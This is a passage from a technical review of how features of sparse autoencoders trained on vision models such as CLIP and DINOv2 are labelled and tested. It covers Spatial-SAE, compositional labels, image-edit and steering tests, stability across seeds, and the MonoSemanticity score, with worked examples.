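In a patch-level dictionary, a concept's region in an image can also be split among several features. A feature for grass may be inactive on some patches in the middle of a lawn, where other features are active instead. Mencattini and colleagues trace this partly to the training objective, which adds up the reconstruction error and sparsity penalty of each patch separately, so shuffling an image's patches would not change the total. The objective therefore does not favour a feature that covers one connected lawn over one that covers the same number of scattered patches.

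The objective treats the patches as statistically independent, which they are not. In DINOv2, a patch's neighbours predicted its activations better than the same number of random patches from the same image did.

Their remedy, Spatial-SAE, splits the feature activations $z_i$ of patch $i$ into two parts, $z_i = s_i + r_i$. The smooth part $s_i$ represents what the patch shares with its surroundings, such as belonging to a lawn. The local part $r_i$ represents what is particular to the patch, such as an edge or a small object. Each part has its own features. The encoder first estimates the smooth part from up to 12 neighbouring patches, without using the patch itself. It then subtracts the reconstruction this gives and encodes the remainder as the local part. Training adds a penalty to the usual objective:

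$$\frac{\mu}{2}\Big[\sum_{i \sim j} \lVert s_i - s_j \rVert^2 \;+\; \kappa \sum_i \lVert r_i \rVert^2 - \sum_{i \sim j} \lVert r_i - r_j \rVert^2\Big]$$

The sums over $i \sim j$ run over pairs of neighbouring patches, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first sum grows when neighbours have different smooth parts. Together, the other two sums shrink when neighbours have contrasting local parts, and the constant $\kappa$ keeps their total from falling below zero.

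This discourages holes because a hole adds pairs of neighbouring patches whose activations differ. If only patches that share an edge count as neighbours, and a smooth feature has an activation of 1 wherever it fires, a solid block of 4 by 4 patches away from the edge of the image has 16 such pairs, all along its outline. A one-patch hole in the interior adds four more, for a total of 20. If the same 16 patches were scattered with no two touching, there would be 64.

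Mencattini and colleagues compared the two designs on DINOv2 and ADE20K. Both had 3,072 features, with 16 active per patch. Normalised F1 is again a percentage of the linear classifier's F1, averaged over the classes that the classifier detects reliably (F1 above 0.6).

| Variant | Normalised F1, ordinary | Normalised F1, Spatial-SAE | Variance reconstructed, ordinary | Variance reconstructed, Spatial-SAE |
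|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 57.5% | 65.4% | 70.4% | 52.4% |
| BatchTopK | 55.9% | 60.3% | 69.2% | 52.4% |
| JumpReLU | 52.1% | 56.7% | 52.2% | 41.4% |
| ReLU | 50.5% | 55.5% | 53.7% | 39.1% |

For every variant, matching improved but reconstruction got worse. For TopK, region coherence also rose from 15.5 to 25.9. This score measures how much more similar two patches' feature activations are when both patches lie in the same annotated region, compared with pairs the same distance apart that do not. With the settings chosen on ADE20K, the method also improved both scores on COCO-Stuff, a second dataset with outlined objects and backgrounds.

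Smoothing alone does not explain the gain. When Mencattini and colleagues applied the smoothing penalty to all features, without a separate local part, normalised F1 was about 6 points lower at the strength they chose. At a hundred times that strength, region coherence was higher still but normalised F1 collapsed, so a high coherence score is not enough to show that features match concepts.

Spatial-SAE loses a substantial amount of reconstruction. With 64 active features per patch, it reconstructs 61.1 per cent of the variance, the same as an ordinary TopK dictionary with 8. At this equal reconstruction, their normalised F1 scores are 61.0 and 58.0, so Spatial-SAE's advantage shrinks from about 8 points to 3, and it needs eight times as many active features to achieve it. Mencattini and colleagues argue that interpretability matters more than reconstruction, and that most of the loss is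 in detail that changes quickly from patch to patch, where they expect few concepts. This argument is reasonable for lawns and ceilings, which make up much of ADE20K's annotated area, but less convincing for thin objects or patterns such as the markings on a butterfly's wing.

This study also computes F1 only on images that contain the class, so a grass feature's score does not drop if the feature fires on carpets in rooms without grass. The score therefore shows that Spatial-SAE features cover their objects more completely, but not that they respond to only one concept. To test that, Mencattini and colleagues had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, look at the seven images that most activated a feature and rate how consistent the active regions were. The ratings improved for all four variants, but they covered only the best feature for each class, not typical features.

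### Labels made from several concepts

When a concept is split across several features, it should be matched to several features rather than one. A feature that responds to both buses and trucks needs a label with more than one concept. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) describes how Mu and Andreas extended Network Dissection in 2020 to allow such labels. Each label is a logical formula, such as "(cat or car) and white". To score it, one combines the human-drawn masks according to the formula and computes the IoU of the result with the unit's own mask, as for a single concept.

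The feature from the earlier example fires on 60 bus patches and 40 truck patches, in a dataset with 200 bus patches and 50 truck patches. Its IoU is 0.25 for "bus", 0.36 for "truck" and 0.40 for "bus or truck". The gain over "truck" is small because the feature misses most bus patches, but the combined label includes the bus patches that make up most of its activations. Formulas can also describe absorption, since "animal and not dog" perfectly labels the absorbed animal feature above.

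The difficulty is the number of possible formulas. Broden's 1,197 concepts, combined using OR, AND and AND NOT in formulas of up to three concepts, give about 15 billion candidates for each unit. Researchers therefore usually use beam search, which scores single concepts, keeps the best few, extends each by one concept, and repeats. Beam search can miss the best formula when the concepts in it score poorly on their own. For example, "stripes" and "belly" might both be dropped at the first step, even though "stripes AND belly" fits perfectly.

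La Rosa and Gilpin developed the first algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best formula in a comparable time. It calculates the highest IoU that a partial formula could still reach, and discards the formula if that is below the best score found so far. Using it, they found that beam search missed the best formula in 10 to 40 per cent of cases when annotations overlapped. Their experiments cover neurons in convolutional networks, and they leave transformers to future work. The calculation needs only binary masks, so it should also work for sparse autoencoder features, but a dictionary of 16,384 features would require a separate search for each one.

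Longer formulas also fit better simply because they are more flexible. If "A or B" doesn't improve on "A", the search can keep "A", so allowing more concepts never lowers the best score. A feature that responds to several unrelated things can therefore get a respectable IoU with a long list of concepts joined by OR. The formula shows which labels the feature covers, but not whether they are related.

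### General or polysemantic

A general feature can score very badly against specific labels. For example, 118 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds. If a feature fires on every dog and nothing else, with equally many images per breed, its F1 is 1 for "dog" but 0.017 for any single breed. In one of the first dictionaries for CLIP, from 2024, the top images of dog features mixed many breeds, and these features were less specific to single classes than features for other things. This doesn't establish whether the dictionary can tell breeds apart, because that depends on its other features.

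ImageNet makes it possible to check for such broader concepts automatically, because its classes come from WordNet, which arranges them in a tree. For example, Pembroke corgi belongs to corgi, which belongs to dog. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, used the tree to study features of DINOv2's class token. For each feature, they listed the classes it activates on and found the smallest WordNet category that contains them all. They then computed two scores:

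- Ontological coverage is the number of classes the feature activates on, divided by the number of ImageNet classes in that category.
- Height is the average number of steps in the tree from those classes up to the category, which indicates how general the category is.

At layer 24 of 40, most features activated either on a single class or on many dissimilar ones. An exception was a feature that activated on seven species of bird. Its coverage was 0.119, which implies a category of 59 classes. At layer 36, 90 features activated on several classes and covered their category completely. These categories included whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and the group that contains sharks and rays. Each of these features has a simple name one or more levels up the class hierarchy, though it would seem to mix concepts if compared only with single class labels.

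A longer paper, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), adds up the results for all 40 layers. Of 491,520 features, 479 had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of the same number of random vectors and none of the 61,440 neurons. Having eight times as many features as neurons doesn't explain the difference, because at the features' rate about 60 neurons would have exceeded 0.99. Still, only about one feature in a thousand reached this level.

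High coverage is good evidence that a feature is general, but low coverage is weak evidence that it is polysemantic. Olson and colleagues note that a single stray class can sharply lower the score. If a feature activates on all 59 bird classes and one aircraft class, the smallest category that contains them may include most of ImageNet. If that category had 900 classes, adding the aircraft would lower coverage from 1 to 0.07. A feature that activates on only one class always has a coverage of 1, so coverage has to be read together with height. Coverage also depends on how WordNet groups classes. A feature for striped animals would activate on zebras and tigers, which are far apart in the tree, and get a low score even though the concept is easy to name.

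Measures based on image similarity avoid the fixed tree but have trouble with the same distinction. The Monosemanticity Score, which Grandien and colleagues use, is the average similarity between the images that activate a feature, with more weight on those that activate it strongly. The score is low for a feature that responds to buses and lemons, but also fairly low for one that responds to all animals. Grandien and colleagues treat a low score as a sign that a feature is abstract, and expect a general feature to score lower than the specific ones linked to it. The score alone therefore can't distinguish a general feature from a polysemantic one.

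One useful check is to test the feature on things outside its label. If a feature for buses and trucks really represents large road vehicles, it should also fire on coaches and fire engines. There is no reason to expect this if it merely combines two separate concepts. A feature for birds in CLIP, one of Grandien and colleagues' examples, would pass a similar test in an unexpected way. The features linked to it include one for angels, probably because of their wings and feathers, so "winged and feathered" may be a better name than "bird".

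Another of their examples shows that whether a feature is polysemantic can depend on how the concept is defined. A CLIP feature for "pool" covers swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables, so it is polysemantic if judged by what the pictures show. But CLIP learned from captions, which often use the same word for swimming pools and billiards, and Grandien and colleagues attribute the grouping to that shared word. The feature has a single meaning if the concept is an image whose caption might contain "pool". The shared word would not explain the same grouping in DINOv2, which learned without text.

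## Testing whether a label holds

A feature can match a concept well and still respond to something else. Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs of boats, 95 of which also show water, and another 15 show water without a boat. A feature that responds only to water fires on 110 photographs, 95 of which contain a boat. Its F1 for "boat" is 0.90, so "boat" looks like an excellent label. Comparing the patches where the feature fires with outlines of the boats would expose this mistake, but outlines help less when two properties occupy the same patches, like the colour and texture of a wing.

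Klotz and colleagues found a similar case in COCO. The feature they matched to "sports ball" responded most strongly to four tennis scenes, at least one of which had no visible ball.

A label is a hypothesis, and *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* argues that such hypotheses need controlled experiments. Editing the image is the strongest test, since it shows whether the concept itself turns the feature on. Editing the feature shows whether the rest of the model uses it as the label implies. Retraining the dictionary gives the weakest evidence because it shows only whether the feature reappears, and a water feature mislabelled "boat" could reappear every time.

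### Editing the image

Testing the boat label requires two images that are identical except for the boat. Klotz and colleagues made two sets of these pairs with Flux2, an image generator that can edit an existing picture.

For the bird set, synCUB, Klotz and colleagues gave the generator a photograph of a bird and a second photograph showing the desired attribute, such as a spotted breast. They instructed it to change that attribute and keep the bird's identity, pose and background. They made 3,063 pairs and kept 2,933, covering 43 attributes.

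For synCOCO, the generator removes every instance of one kind of object from an everyday scene. It doesn't add objects, because there is often no plausible place for a new one. Of 9,000 pairs, 2,534 remained, covering 79 of COCO's 80 kinds of object.

People checked every remaining synCOCO pair. For synCUB, they checked only the 54 per cent that an image classifier had flagged as doubtful. In a later blind check, they rejected 10.7 per cent of a sample of unflagged pairs, so roughly one in ten of the unchecked edits is probably faulty. They also rejected 20.7 per cent of the flagged pairs in that check, although the first review had removed only about 8 per cent of them, so judgements of whether an edit is clean evidently vary between reviewers and occasions.

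The score for these pairs is the Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score, or TAPAScore. It uses the groups of up to three features from the matching step, each of which is either active (1) or inactive (0) on an image. The response to an edit is the value after the edit minus the value before it, and

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average response of the groups for added concepts, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the average response of the groups for removed ones.

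Suppose an edit changes a bird's breast from plain to spotted. If the "spotted" group switches on, its response is +1, and if the "plain" group switches off, its response is −1. The score is then 1 − (−1) = 2, the maximum. If the "plain" group switches off again in a second pair of images but the "spotted" group doesn't switch on, the average responses are −1 for "plain" and 0.5 for "spotted", and the score falls to 1.5. When the edits are all removals, as in synCOCO, the maximum is 1. The water feature scores 0 because it stays active when the boat disappears.

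A feature that never fires on the pair also scores 0, so a low score doesn't always mean the label is wrong. If a group detects only 40 per cent of the boats in the original images, its score for removing boats can't exceed 0.4, even if it responds only to boats. The score also ignores changes in strength, so a feature that drops from 10 to 0.1 when the boat disappears counts as unchanged.

Klotz and colleagues checked that the score falls to nearly zero for untrained autoencoders and random activations. They also found that groups matched to concepts the edit should not have affected switched on or off in 12 per cent of cases on synCOCO and 21 per cent on synCUB. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, but about one unrelated label in five changes on the bird images in synCUB. Some of these changes may be due to faulty edits, or to general features such as "yellow" that belong to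 the groups of several attributes.

For dictionaries trained on CLIP, a better match with the annotations did not always mean a better response to edits:

| Variant | Edit score on synCUB as the dictionary grows | Edit score on synCOCO as the dictionary grows |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | peaks early, then falls sharply | rises, then falls at large sizes |
| BatchTopK | rises and falls with the matching score | rises, then falls at large sizes |
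| Matryoshka | rises and falls with the matching score | rises up to 2,048 features, then levels off, but is lower overall than the others |
| JumpReLU | roughly stable | falls only at 4,096 features |

The problem is clearest for TopK on the bird data. Its match with the annotations kept improving as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, but its response to edits began to worsen well before that. A plausible explanation is that a larger dictionary has more features that merely accompany a concept, and the matching step doesn't separate these from features that detect it. Subtracting the score of an untrained autoencoder, as Klotz and colleagues do, corrects for chance matches but not for features that accompany a concept, since a water feature, for example, does match "boat" better than chance.

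Across all variants and sizes, matching scores and edit scores were positively correlated on synCUB. On synCOCO, the correlation was close to zero for groups of features and negative for single features. Each data point is a whole dictionary, so the negative correlation means that choosing a dictionary by its matching score can lead to worse labels. It doesn't mean that the best-matched labels within a dictionary are the least reliable.

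Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size. This advice applies mainly to CLIP, because the declines were milder for DINOv2, and its Matryoshka dictionaries had their highest edit score on synCUB at the largest sizes.

### Finding the patches that drive a feature

Few concepts have ready-made pairs of edited images, but *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* presents a method, CaFE, that works on any image. CaFE traces a feature's activation back through the transformer and estimates how much each input patch contributed to that activation. The patches that contribute most often differ from those where the feature is active.

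In one example from CLIP, a feature that the paper calls "despair" was most active on a patch of bare floor. Patches elsewhere in the picture, which showed spilled pills, caused this activation, and the feature was active only when a frowning face was also present. Comparing the feature's activation with outlined objects would probably have labelled it "floor".

To check these estimates, the researchers started with a blank image and inserted the original image's patches one at a time. The feature's activation recovered faster when they inserted the patches with the highest estimated contribution first than when they started with the most active patches. They also inspected the first 100 features in each layer by eye. At layer 22 of a large CLIP model, about 14 per cent of these features were most active somewhere other than the patches that caused the activation. Such features were rare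 before layer 9.

CaFE can therefore correct a label that names the wrong part of the picture. It is less useful when the right patch has several properties. If the patches that drive the feature show a red sail, the feature could still stand for red, cloth or boats.

### Editing the feature

One can also change the feature instead of the image and see whether the model's output moves towards the label. Kulkarni and colleagues measure this with a steerability score. They give a CLIP image encoder a plain white image, set one feature to a fixed high value on every token, and pass the result to LLaVA, a language model that takes its visual input from CLIP. They then ask LLaVA to say in one word what the image shows. The score is the similarity in meaning between this word and the feature's CLIP-Dissect label.

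They split the 65,536 features of their Matryoshka dictionary at the average of each score:

| | Steerability above average | Steerability below average |
|---|---|---|
| Label fits the activations better than average | 12,348 (19%) | 13,022 (20%) |
| Label fits the activations worse than average | 16,403 (25%) | 23,763 (36%) |

How well a label fits a feature's activations only weakly predicts what the feature does to the output. Steerability is above average for 49 per cent of the features whose label fits well and for 41 per cent of the others.

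A high steerability score requires LLaVA's answer to resemble the label, so it supports the labels of the 16,403 features in the lower left, which looked doubtful from activations alone. Kulkarni and colleagues describe these features as steering the output well but lacking a clear meaning. A low score is harder to interpret. The label may be wrong, the feature may not affect LLaVA's answer, or one word may be too little to judge by. For example, a correctly labelled "striped" feature could make LLaVA answer "zebra".

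Joseph and colleagues used "steerability" in a different sense, to mean how precisely a unit affects CLIP's output, and they compared features and neurons on this measure. The score is the sum of the squared changes in the probabilities that CLIP assigns to a list of words. If all the probability moves evenly onto $n$ words, the score is about $1/n$, so their cutoff of 0.10 corresponds to ten words or fewer. The score measures how concentrated the effect is, without using the label. A feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally would score 0.5, well above the cutoff.

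A language model can also describe the steered image in its own words, giving a second label to compare with the first. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues did this for the image encoders of two multimodal models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3, in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026). From the images that most activated one feature, the language model described the feature as a bird perched on a branch among blossoms. Given a blank image with the feature added, it described only intertwining branches with small dark berries. The first description probably included the bird because birds often sit on branches in photographs.

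To see how often this happens, the researchers took the 300 features on which the two methods differed most in how well their descriptions matched the active patches. For InternVL3, 125 features that steering identified as background received an animal label from the top images when those images were shown whole, with the active regions highlighted. The number fell to 19 when the researchers hid the inactive patches instead. Because they chose features on which the methods disagreed, these figures don't show how common the error is in a whole dictionary, but they suggest that hiding the inactive patches is an easy way to avoid most of it.

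Steering alone usually gave worse labels. Ferrando and colleagues scored the descriptions with generated pictures, much as *CoSy* does. For Gemma 3, a picture generated from the description activated the feature more than a random photograph did in 68 per cent of comparisons when the description came from steering, 79 per cent when it came from highlighted top images, and 84 per cent when it used both. On this test, descriptions from top images were also more accurate when the steered description agreed with them, so agreement between the two is a useful check on a label.

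All of these tests express the result in words, which may be too coarse for fine visual differences. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, turn the altered activations back into a picture instead. They multiply a feature's activation by a factor $\gamma$ and add only the resulting change to the original patch vector:

$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\, z_k w_k$$

Here $h$ is the patch vector, $z_k$ the feature's activation and $w_k$ its direction. They make this change on the patches that account for at least 80 per cent of the feature's total activation, and a separately trained decoder converts the result into an image. Adding only the change prevents the autoencoder's reconstruction errors from affecting the image. For one bird feature, the top images did not show whether the feature stood for pale tail feathers, the pose of the tail or a bird in flight. Strengthening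 the feature turned the tail white but did not change its pose.

To measure how much such pictures help, Gu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Terra, a multimodal model, an explanation of a feature and two new images, and asked which image activated the feature more. The two images were similar overall but differed strongly in the feature's activation. Guessing would be right half the time. These are the results for 1,000 DINOv3 features per dataset:

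| Explanation given | NABirds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Top images | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Top images and images with low activation | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| The same, plus reconstructions | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

The reconstructions improved the result in seven of eight settings, including those for a second model, but only by 0.4 to 1.8 points. Adding images on which the feature is weak or inactive helped more and needs no decoder. The first row matters most for labelling. On birds and cars, even a full written description predicted activations only moderately better than chance, so a single word from a fixed list would probably do no better.

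The reconstructions aren't always faithful. When Gu and colleagues turned a patch feature up or down, its response moved in the intended direction only 64.4 per cent of the time. The figure was 87.0 per cent for class-token features, which they changed indirectly through the patch features that influence them most. A single reconstruction is therefore weak evidence for a patch feature's label, and looking for the same visual change across several images is safer.

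### Retraining the dictionary

A sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, so a different seed can produce a different dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features on the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. Only 30 per cent of the features were shared across seeds. ReLU dictionaries were more stable than TopK ones, even at equal sparsity.

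To test whether a labelled feature reappears, one can train a second dictionary and look for a feature with nearly the same direction. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) did this for whole dictionaries from CLIP and DINOv2 in *Beyond SAEs*, with three seeds each. They paired the features of two dictionaries one to one to maximize the pairs' total cosine similarity, and reported the average.

They also introduced ConSDL, a method with no encoder. For each input, it searches step by step for the sparse combination of features that best reconstructs the activation, then updates the features' directions. Training it on CLIP took about ten times as long as training a TopK autoencoder of the same size.

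Their probing test measures how well a dictionary's features detect known classes. For each class in six image collections, covering objects, scenes, food, textures and facial emotions, they picked the single feature that best separated training images with and without the class. They then computed its average precision on new images. The results below are for CLIP dictionaries of 12,288 features, with about 128 active per token:

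| Dictionary | Similarity across seeds | Probing score of the best single feature |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.525 | 0.48 |
| TopK | 0.558 | 0.46 |
| BatchTopK | 0.480 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka | 0.271 | 0.42 |
| ConSDL | 0.780 | 0.52 |

The Matryoshka dictionaries had little in common. For comparison, in Choi and colleagues' tests on artificial data, dictionaries that had recovered almost none of the true features still reached a similarity of about 0.18. Yet the probing scores varied by only about 0.01 between seeds for every dictionary in the table, including the Matryoshka ones. Each new dictionary had detectors of about the same average quality, even when the features themselves differed. The claim that a dictionary has a good detector for dogs is therefore likely to hold after retraining, but the more specific claim that feature 3,107 is the model's dog feature may not.

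This matters for the mask results, where Matryoshka dictionaries from DINOv3 matched ADE20K's classes better than a plain ReLU dictionary. The model and settings were different, but a high matching score doesn't guarantee that the same features will return.

About 9,000 of ConSDL's features returned with a cosine similarity above 0.7, compared with about 4,000 for the ReLU dictionary. In the examples Choi and colleagues show, returning features kept their meaning. Under all three seeds, one responded to animals in close contact, such as nuzzling or huddling. Some TopK features that did not return were matched with features that responded to unrelated images.

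Even a feature that reappears reliably may depend on the training method. One ReLU feature for beer bottles corresponded to five ConSDL features, including features for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. Both sets of labels can be correct, so neither shows that CLIP has a single "beer bottle" concept.

A feature that doesn't reappear when the autoencoder is retrained with a different seed isn't necessarily noise. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while removing an unstable one makes little difference. But groups of unstable features often span a small region of the activation space that recurs across seeds, although the autoencoder divides it into different features each time. In such cases, labelling the region makes more sense than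 labelling any one feature in it.

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines six statistics from a single training run to predict which features will reappear when the dictionary is retrained. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the prediction ranks the stable one higher about 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent when it uses only how often each feature fires. Stability also depended heavily on sparsity. With the most training data, about 64 per cent of features were stable when 64 were active at a time, and almost none were stable when 256 were active. If the same statistics work for CLIP and DINO, researchers could identify the labels least likely to hold after retraining without the expense of training a second dictionary.

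## Checking whether features are more monosemantic than neurons

A feature's label can pass all of these tests without showing that the sparse autoencoder was worth training, because labels for some neurons would pass too. Testing whether features are generally more monosemantic than neurons requires comparing the two groups.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test scores features and neurons on the same images and with the same concept vocabulary. It also uses equal numbers of each, since the best match in a larger group tends to score higher by chance.

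Suppose a dataset has 100 images, 10 of which show a concept, and a meaningless feature is active on 10 images at random. The probability that exactly $k$ of those images show the concept is

$$P(k) = \binom{10}{k}\binom{90}{10-k} \Big/ \binom{100}{10}$$

On average, only one of them does. The probability of four or more is about 0.8 per cent, and a feature that gets this far has an F1 of at least 0.40. That is rare for a single feature, but some feature will do it about 65 per cent of the time in a group of 128, and almost always in a group of 4,096:

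| Number of random features | Chance that the best F1 is at least 0.40 | At least 0.50 | At least 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 65% | 8% | 0.4% |
| 768 | 99.8% | 40% | 2% |
| 4,096 | almost 100% | 94% | 12% |
| 24,576 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 54% |

Stevens and colleagues' CLIP dictionary has 24,576 features for 768 neurons. If these units were all noise, at least one feature would still reach an F1 of 0.60 for about half of such concepts, while at least one neuron would do so for about one in forty.

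Luck matters most for concepts that appear in few images. If a concept appears in 100 of 1,000 images and each feature is active on 100, an F1 of 0.40 requires 40 shared images, while chance predicts 10. An overlap that large practically never happens by chance, even among a million features.

Scoring the labels on new images removes coincidental matches, but a larger dictionary still has more chances to contain a good detector. That helps it cover many concepts, but doesn't show that its typical feature is more monosemantic than a typical neuron. To compare typical units, researchers can train a dictionary with as many features as there are neurons, or randomly sample that many from a larger dictionary.

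Subtracting the score of an untrained autoencoder, as Klotz and colleagues do, can overcorrect. Suppose a small and a large dictionary both contain a detector with an F1 of 0.90, and the best chance match is 0.40 in the small dictionary and 0.50 in the large one. The adjusted score is then 0.50 for the small dictionary and 0.40 for the large one, although their detectors are equally good.

An untrained autoencoder is also a useful control. Its directions are random, but it receives the vision model's real activations and makes them sparse in the same way as a trained one. If the trained autoencoder scores no higher, its score comes from the vision model and the sparsity, not from the autoencoder's training. Random activations are a weaker control because they have no connection to the images.

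The scoring rule also has to suit both features and neurons, so average precision is fairer than counting every value above zero as a detection.

### Rotating a layer's axes

The rotation experiment in *Network Dissection* meets most of these conditions. Bau and colleagues used the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, which they had trained to recognise places. They applied a random rotation to the layer's axes, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The images, the Broden vocabulary and the number of units stayed the same, and the rotated layer contained the same information. But the units detected fewer distinct concepts as the rotation increased, so AlexNet's training must have aligned some concepts with individual units.

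Rotation may make little difference in the residual stream of a vision transformer, because its axes are close to arbitrary. The experiment requires no training, so it would be easy to add to any comparison on CLIP or DINO.

In 2023, Doumanoglou and colleagues learned new axes for several convolutional networks without concept labels, and found that the layers were more interpretable along these axes than along the original ones, on scores based on Network Dissection. Their method groups patch activations into clusters and favours solutions in which each patch belongs to only a few clusters. It doesn't try to reconstruct the activations, so the directions are not sparse autoencoder features.

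Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, extended the method to learn two directions per concept. One detects the concept in a patch, and the other changes how strongly the patch represents it. They again used Network Dissection to name the detectors, which often scored substantially better than directions from PCA and nonnegative matrix factorisation. These results support the idea that learned directions can be easier to name than neurons, but they are indirect evidence about sparse autoencoders on vision transformers.

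### The MonoSemanticity score

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct comparison of features and neurons in CLIP. It introduces the MonoSemanticity score, which Grandien and colleagues also use. The score needs no concept labels, only a separate image encoder to measure how similar images are.

For a set of images, let $s_{nm}$ be the cosine similarity between the separate encoder's embeddings of images $n$ and $m$. Let $\tilde a_n$ be the unit's activation on image $n$, rescaled so that its lowest value in the dataset is 0 and its highest is 1. The score is the average similarity over all pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both activate the unit:

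$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n\, \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n\, \tilde a_m}$$

Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 on two pictures of parrots, 0.5 on a picture of a ruler, and 0 on everything else. The parrot pictures have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.1 to the ruler picture. The parrot pair has a weight of 1 and the two mixed pairs have a weight of 0.5 each, so the score is (0.8 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 2, or 0.45. If the activation on the ruler were only 0.1, the score would be 0.68.

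With 50,000 images there are 1.25 billion pairs, which makes the calculation slow. Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, avoid going through them one by one. If $h_n$ is the embedding of image $n$, scaled to length 1, the numerator equals

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big\lVert \textstyle\sum_n \tilde a_n h_n \big\rVert^2 - \sum_n \tilde a_n^2\Big)$$

and the denominator has a similar form, so a single pass through the images is enough. For a dataset of this size, it cut the time from 18.8 minutes to 0.9 seconds.

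Pach and colleagues trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries on ImageNet, mostly using class tokens from a large CLIP vision transformer, with about 20 features active per image. DINOv2 judged the similarity of the images. An earlier version of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* gives detailed results, including a second set with a smaller CLIP model as the judge. These are the figures for Matryoshka dictionaries on CLIP's final 768-number output:

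| | Neurons | Features, same number | 4 times as many | 16 times | 64 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, DINOv2 as judge | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Highest score, DINOv2 as judge | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Lowest score, DINOv2 as judge | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 | −0.07 | −0.12 |
| Average score, CLIP as judge | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

The second column gives the fairest comparison because it has as many features as neurons. About 90 per cent of these features scored higher than the neurons, so the larger size of most dictionaries can't explain the difference. The result also held for three other image encoders. With equal numbers of units, the highest score rose from 0.01 to 0.83 for SigLIP, which, like CLIP, learned from captioned images, and to 0.79 for a model that learned from images alone.

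The effect of width is less clear. The highest score generally rises with the number of features, but the lowest falls, and the average peaks when there are four times as many features as neurons. One would expect a wider spread with more features, many of which rarely activate. For example, a feature that activates on only two nearly identical photographs gets a score close to 1.

The average score fell sharply as the dictionaries became less sparse, from 0.37 with one feature active per image to 0.19 with ten, 0.16 with 20 and 0.07 with 50. Over the same range, the share of variance that the dictionary reconstructed rose from 31 to 75 per cent. (According to the caption, these dictionaries were 16 times as wide as the layer, but the figures match those for a dictionary as wide as the layer.) With only one active feature per image, the dictionary sorts images into groups, much as *k*-means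 does, and the score does not penalise splitting one concept among many groups.

### Agreement with people and class labels

To check the score against human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 images that most activated each of two units and asked which set's images looked more alike and more focused on one thing. The 71 participants compared 1,000 pairs of units. Each pair received three answers, and the majority decided the result.

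People chose the unit with the higher score in 82.8 per cent of cases. This fell to 56.6 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and rose to 100 per cent when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. The overall figure gives equal weight to differences of every size up to 0.9, but two features from the same dictionary usually have closer scores. In the dictionary with an average score of 0.23, the standard deviation was 0.19, so two random features would typically differ by about 0.2. For differences of that size, people chose the higher-scoring unit roughly 66 to 71 per cent of the time. The score is therefore better for comparing groups of features than for ranking individual ones.

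Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues provide separate evidence that the score tracks something people recognise. They added it to the training objective, so that training favoured features whose images resemble each other. This also raised class purity, the share of a feature's images that belong to its most common class, for every combination of image encoder and autoencoder they tested. The largest increase was from 0.152 to 0.723.

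They also show that a feature can score well while responding to a mixture of concepts. One CLIP feature ranked 426th in its dictionary by this score, and its strongest activations were on polar bears and ice. Its weaker activations included sports and food, but these had little effect on the score because it weights each pair by activation strength.

### How much of the gain comes from sparsity

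The neurons' scores in the table are suspiciously uniform. The best and worst neurons both have a score of 0.01, and the standard deviation across neurons is only 0.0002. It is unlikely that all 768 neurons are equally hard to interpret.

This result follows from how the formula weights pairs of images. A feature is zero on most images, so most pairs have no weight. A neuron takes both positive and negative values, and rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 puts a typical image near the middle. Nearly every pair then counts, so the neuron's score is close to the average similarity of the whole dataset.

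Suppose 50 of 50,000 images show koalas, and the koala images have an average similarity of 0.8. A feature with an activation of 1 on the koalas and 0 elsewhere scores 0.8. A neuron might also have its 50 highest values on the koalas, but be at about 0.5 on everything else after rescaling. The 1,225 koala pairs then have a weight of 1, while the other 1.25 billion pairs have weights of about 0.25 or more, so the koalas contribute only about 0.0004 per cent of the total weight and the neuron scores about 0.01. But the feature and the neuron have the same top images, and a person would give them the same name.

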